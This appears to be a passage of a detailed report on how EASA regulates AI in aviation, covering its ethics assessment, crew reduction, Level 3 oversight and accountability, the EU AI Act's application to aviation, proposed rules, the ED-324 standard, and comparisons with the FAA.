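Every applicant must also carry out an ethics-based assessment. EASA took the assessment's seven headings from the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist that a European Commission expert group published in 2020, and adapted the questions to aviation. EASA's other objectives already cover much of the list.

| ALTAI heading | What the ethics objectives require |
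|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No over-reliance, emotional attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Nothing further |
| Privacy and data governance | Compliance with data protection law |
| Transparency | Nothing further |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias that could harm performance or safety |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Telling users that they are dealing with AI; an environmental analysis; plans for new skills and for loss of skill |
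| Accountability | Nothing further; other objectives cover auditing and risk management, and the rest is outside EASA's remit |

A safety assessment mostly examines what happens when something fails, while the ethics assessment also covers harm from systems that work as intended. For example, people lose skills because an AI does their job well. EASA asks applicants to consider that a system that makes flying more efficient could increase traffic and therefore emissions.

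The fairness objective covers unfair treatment only when it also affects performance or safety, which is narrower than its heading suggests. It applies to a speech recogniser that understands some accents poorly, because this is unfair to the pilots who have them and also endangers the flight. A staff-assessment tool that disadvantaged one group without affecting performance or safety would fall outside it. EASA likewise leaves the wider effects of AI on jobs and society to other authorities.

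EASA has since begun to reorganise these objectives. Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, showed in the presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* that over-reliance was moving to the human-factors guidance while attachment stayed under ethics. Over-reliance fits better in the human-factors guidance because engineers can at least test for it in a simulator.

The agency also surveyed aviation professionals in 2024 and 2025, as money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reported. They accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear rules on responsibility and a way for people to intervene when automated systems make important decisions.

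In July 2026 EASA was preparing a survey of the general public, to compare its views with those of the professionals. money.ro listed five scenarios: safe automatic drone landing, traffic planning before flights, predictive maintenance, autonomous taxiing, and airport planning such as gate allocation. The answers can influence EASA's guidance, but public approval will not replace certification or make an unsafe system acceptable.

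### Fewer pilots is a separate question

Proxima both gives authority to an AI and removes a pilot, but either change can happen without the other. Many small aircraft already fly with one pilot and no AI, while Boeing's taxiing system assumes the usual crew of two.

Manufacturers have proposed two ways of reducing airline crews. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are aboard, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is aboard. Airbus has pursued the first idea for its A350 airliner, and Dassault for its Falcon 10X business jet.

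A 2025 study commissioned by EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The difficulties included fatigue, grogginess after waking, incapacitation and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. EASA then turned to "smart cockpit" technology that might first make two-pilot flights safer. Pilots' unions, including the ECA, oppose both forms of reduced crewing.

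Those difficulties exist whatever software the aircraft carries. AI could help with some of them, for example by detecting that a pilot has fallen asleep. But the applicant would then have to show that the aircraft is safe while nobody is supervising the AI.

The ECA's objection to AI authority is also broader than its objection to smaller crews. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Level 1 is compatible with that position, but Level 2B is not, even with two pilots aboard. The ECA bases its warning on the technology's current maturity and the difficulty of understanding "black box" systems. The objection is reasonable while applicants cannot fully meet EASA's assurance objectives at the highest levels of criticality, but better evidence could weaken it. The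 unions have other reasons for wanting a second pilot, and those would need a separate answer.

### Level 3 and accountability

When EASA released the proposed Issue 3 in June 2026, it said that Level 3 opens the way to operations in which the user is remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft offers two substitutes for continuous supervision: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate technical system supervises in place of a person.

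Remote oversight depends on the system alerting its supervisor, who may never learn of a failure that the system does not detect. Daedalean's landing system had such a failure when it briefly tracked a river as a runway. Even when an alert arrives in time, the supervisor may be responsible for several drones and have to work out what one of them has been doing. Delegated oversight does not rely on human attention, but the applicant must then prove that the second system is reliable and does not fail in the same situations as the first.

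EASA's Guillaume Soudain told Aviation Week, in *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, that no level of AI would be entirely free of human oversight, because full oversight of the design phase is mandatory at every level. Design oversight is a weaker safeguard than a pilot's ability to intervene, because designers have to foresee the dangerous situation.

In Issue 2, EASA said that the user remains accountable throughout Level 2, as in current practice. This is already debatable at Level 2B, where a pilot might have to answer for a decision that the AI made with some independence. For Level 3, EASA said that future guidance would have to consider how the transfer of authority affects accountability. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still listed "Who remains responsible for the decision or action" among the questions about advanced automation for authorities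 to raise with applicants.

Those who might be held responsible for an accident include the designer, the company operating the aircraft and, at Level 3A, the remote supervisor. A supervisor who receives an alert seconds before a collision has little control, so blaming that person would do little to make later flights safer. At Level 3B there is no user to hold responsible or interview, and investigators would depend heavily on the recorded data. EASA notes, however, that official safety investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish individual responsibility.

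## Which of this is binding, and how do other authorities proceed?

Almost none of EASA's AI guidance is law yet. By September 2026 the agency had consulted on one set of draft rules and still had to propose a second. Its concept papers are not binding by themselves, but EASA can require a company to follow them in a particular project. The EU AI Act is binding, but it applies to aviation indirectly.

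### How the AI Act applies to aviation

The AI systems that the Act treats as high-risk include safety components of products that need independent assessment under certain EU laws, which are listed in two sections of an annex. Makers of products covered by Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Civil aviation is in Section B, to which only a few articles of the Act apply.

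Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends the Basic Regulation so that when the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". This duty falls on the Commission, not on manufacturers or airlines, and the Commission relies on EASA to draft its rules. EASA and the national authorities approve and inspect as before.

"Taken into account" is a loose standard, which may matter a lot for bias, for example. Under the Act's article on data, which Waller quotes, developers must look for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. EASA's fairness objective covers unfair bias only if it could also harm performance or safety. The Commission could argue that EASA's narrower objective suits aviation, but that phrase doesn't settle whether the objective would be enough.

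In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. It made three changes that matter here.

First, it added the same duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation. The original Article 108 covered the airworthiness of aircraft, air traffic management and drones. The additions extend the duty to crew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The law describes this as a technical correction, but it affects EASA's work on aerodromes. The agency had planned to treat them as an extra field outside Article 108, and now the Commission must consider the Act's requirements there too.

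The second change was to the dates. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, while the high-risk requirements for AI in products will apply from 2 August 2028. The later date matters less in aviation than elsewhere, because aircraft makers will meet the requirements through aviation rules, and the law sets no deadline for writing those rules. It does set one for machinery, which it moved from Section A to Section B. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online explanation of the law, this relocates the protection for machinery without removing it. The Commission must write the Act's requirements into the machinery rules, and the new provisions must apply by 2 August 2028.

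Third, the law clarified that AI that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents this as narrowing the definition. A system that suggests a cruising altitude to save fuel might therefore fall outside Article 108, but it would still need approval under ordinary aviation rules, which cover all installed equipment.

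### The first proposed rules

In its 2023 roadmap, EASA foresaw a "Part-AI", a common set of AI requirements for all of aviation. The rulemaking task that followed, RMT.0742, instead divides the work into two steps. According to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA will first propose a general framework in response to the AI Act, with generic means of compliance and guidance. It will then adapt the rules of each field, starting with those named in Article 108 of the Act. The document lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from aircraft design and pilot licensing to ground handling.

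The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. It puts the common requirements into "detailed specifications". EASA can issue these itself, so they are easier to revise than a Commission regulation, which is useful while the methods are still changing. But the specifications will have general force only once the regulations for each field refer to them. The second proposal is meant to add those references.

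The draft builds on Issue 2 of the concept paper, keeping its material on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a copy of the agency's announcement, the draft is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA left reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI for later. It also kept the concept paper's cautious limits. The agency told Halldale that the draft at first restricts how critical an AI function may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems.

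The AI Act also covers the omitted techniques. A symbolic planner or a language model could be a safety component under the Act while aviation still has no detailed specifications for it. EASA could handle such a system individually, but the applicant would know less in advance about what evidence to prepare.

AI tools that companies use on the ground raise a separate problem. At its 2026 conference, EASA showed Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements. If engineers independently check all of such a tool's output, its errors should not reach the aircraft. EASA said in its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities that a tool checked this way may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that a tool is reliable. If a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

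### Objections and current status

EASA accepted comments on its first proposal until March 2026, about a month longer than the three months it had announced. In September, AVweb found that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. The second proposal, planned for 2026, had not appeared. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, a 2024 survey of the field, projected that the rulemaking task would run until the end of 2027.

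Pilots' unions have publicly criticised the framework because they object to giving AI even limited operational authority. Their position would rule out most of Level 2. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reported warnings that companies may have to invest heavily to comply, and that European firms could lose ground to competitors. It attributed these warnings to unnamed experts and gave no estimate, so they are hard to assess. Small companies would probably be most affected, since collecting and labelling a large independent test set costs a start-up about as much as it costs Airbus.

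Werner (2026) makes a more technical complaint in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a study from the German Aerospace Center. Werner argues that EASA gives developers high-level objectives but little help in turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its model. Developers must use the operating conditions of the whole aircraft system to derive the operational design domain of the AI/ML constituent, then that of each neural network inside it, and keep all of these traceable to one another. The objection is serious because later checks of the data cannot reveal a condition lost at this step. More detailed specifications could help, although such methods more often appear in an industry standard.

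### Has EASA approved a machine-learning system?

Without waiting for the new rules, EASA can impose a special condition on a design with a novel feature that existing specifications don't cover. The condition binds that project, and EASA records the details in a certification review item, a document that settles one question between the agency and the applicant. For machine learning, EASA has issued special condition SC-AI-01, which prescribes the use of EASA's Level 1 guidance. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA said it was already applying the concept papers to certification projects in this way.

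The approvals have taken longer than expected. Daedalean, the start-up that helped EASA develop learning assurance, says that for one product it applied in December 2021, received a certification review item from EASA in April 2022 and hoped for certification in 2023. In October 2024 EASA's programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the framework made a first Level 1 certification possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

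EASA does not appear to have granted an approval since. Its September 2026 paper lists the agency's recent work, including guidance, research and the NPA, but no approved system.

The United States has got further with one function, a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The tool uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins deliberately chose a function of low criticality, at assurance level D, in which the pilot makes every decision. The company gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, the FAA's equivalent of a certification review item. That paper establishes how Collins may show compliance, but the equipment itself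 must be approved separately.

The project is of little help with harder cases, such as a camera that looks for runways. Its network replaces an existing algorithm, which engineers can presumably run to get the right answer for any test input, whereas no algorithm can do the same for the camera. The altitude tool also has few inputs compared with an image, so testers can cover its range much more thoroughly.

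### The standard that both authorities need

An international committee wrote DO-178C, and both EASA and the FAA accept it as a means of compliance for software. An applicant who follows it doesn't have to persuade either regulator that the method is sound. Machine learning has no equivalent, so each applicant has to negotiate a method, and may have to do so separately with EASA and the FAA.

The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are trying to fill the gap through a joint committee, WG-114/G-34. In 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns about the limits of existing standards, and it has since worked on a new one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The new standard shares EASA's main ideas, including the W-shaped process, the machine-learning constituent and learning assurance.

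The draft adds a layer between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware, which stay as they are. Engineers can use the software and hardware standards to show that the code correctly implements its description, but not that the installed model still behaves like the trained one, so they have to check that after integration.

The first edition covers only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for A and B. This matches EASA's limit on supervised learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave a revised planned date of mid-2026, but EASA's September 2026 paper did not list the standard among the available material.

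EASA worried that ED-324 would arrive too late to support its rulemaking. Without the standard, applicants could know what the new specifications require them to show but have no agreed way to show it. EASA would recognise the standard only if it served both aircraft products and air traffic management, covered the whole development of a model, and reflected a wide range of industrial practice.

The FAA had a different worry. It thought the draft concentrated too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry it listed six properties for applicants to turn into requirements and test:

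- how closely the model's output matches the expected output;
- its behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its output;
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

An industry speaker named Ford similarly argues in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. This works well for a level D function. At higher levels, testing alone would take too many independent trials, so evidence about the development process has to provide part of the assurance, although the FAA is right that good records don't guarantee a good model.

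### How the US approach differs

The FAA began looking at machine learning around 2021 and held meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023. It published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's strategy "standards first" and the FAA's "applications first". EASA writes general guidance and then applies it to projects, while the FAA uses projects to find out what guidance it needs.

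| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | General objectives for all applicants | Existing processes, with new methods only where these clearly fall short |
| How it describes AI | Technology that generates outputs for objectives set by people; speaks of "human-AI teaming" | Warns against treating AI as a person; designers and developers remain accountable |
| Learning in service | Model frozen at approval | Separates "learned" from "learning" AI and begins with the former |
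| Levels | Three main levels, by the AI's authority | No such scale among its seven guiding principles |
| Ethics | Compulsory assessment | Not among the seven principles |
| First applications | No learned items at levels A or B | Narrow, less critical functions, for example at level D |
| Where to gain experience | Joint projects, then special conditions | Issue papers; experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as early testing grounds |

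The two authorities take similar positions on the most important safety questions. Both want to begin with frozen models and low criticality, and neither will relax the assurance level on the grounds that a neural network is only one part of a larger system.

EASA and the FAA differ more over the human user. EASA's levels determine how much an applicant must show about teamwork, explanations and override. The FAA warns against treating AI as a person, which suggests some unease with the language of teamwork, because calling software a team member can blur who is responsible for it. EASA recognises part of this problem and avoids attributing awareness to a machine. Unlike the FAA's principles, its levels also separate how much a system may decide from how serious the consequences of its failure could be.

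The FAA's method produced an agreed means of compliance relatively quickly, but only for one simple function, and the next applicant may learn little from it about vision or speech. EASA's method gives applicants more warning of what to prepare, but the agency risks writing objectives without enough experience to know whether anyone can meet them, as happened with the generalisation bounds.

Any difference between the two authorities' requirements is expensive for manufacturers. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost of duplicated certification would make companies give up on machine learning. They want both authorities to accept ED-324, run joint pilot projects and use the existing EU–US safety agreement to recognise each other's findings. They work for companies that would benefit, but their argument is sound because most airliners have to satisfy both regulators.

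### Other authorities and other industries

EASA has promoted its approach abroad without asking others to adopt it whole. At its 2025 conference, it trained officials from Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America in its roadmap. It submitted its September 2026 paper to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation chiefs in Kuala Lumpur, whose documents the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes. In the paper, EASA suggested that authorities share questions and terminology, and warned against copying one regulatory model unchanged. It also listed questions for applicants, such as what the system should not be used for, and advised authorities to find out first where companies already use AI.

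Britain is developing its own requirements. In 2025 its civil aviation regulator surveyed companies about the AI they were building, how mature it was and when they expected to introduce it (UK CAA, 2025). Waller listed projects in SESAR 3, the EU's air traffic management research programme, among EASA's partners.

There is less evidence of EASA's influence outside aviation. LDRA's *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* uses EASA's concept paper to discuss AI in fields including healthcare and railways. But LDRA sells software-testing tools, and a supplier's article does not show that a regulator in either field has adopted the method. The clearest reuse of EASA's ideas is ED-324, an aviation standard.

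Aviation has borrowed ideas from other fields. The committee behind ED-324 drew on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, and on AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. It also used a French white paper on certified systems in aerospace, rail and road transport. Much of learning assurance therefore has counterparts elsewhere. Even without any aviation law, a carmaker or hospital supplier could define operating conditions, keep test data separate, trace the data to their source and check the model again on its final hardware.

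Aviation's institutions are harder to transfer to other fields. An aircraft maker must convince an authority before the product enters service, and the authority can demand the test evidence and attach conditions to a single design. Both sides use agreed classes of failure to judge how much evidence is enough. After an accident, official investigators look for the cause. A developer in another field could follow every step of the W-shaped process without anyone outside the company having the power to reject the result.

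EASA's method also depends on a bounded function, which general-purpose AI lacks. EASA asks an applicant to state the task, the operating limits and the uses to exclude before anyone discusses approval. The supplier of a language model cannot list everything its customers will do with it. A company that uses the model for one defined task could provide this information, but it would usually have no control over the training data and might not know what the data included.
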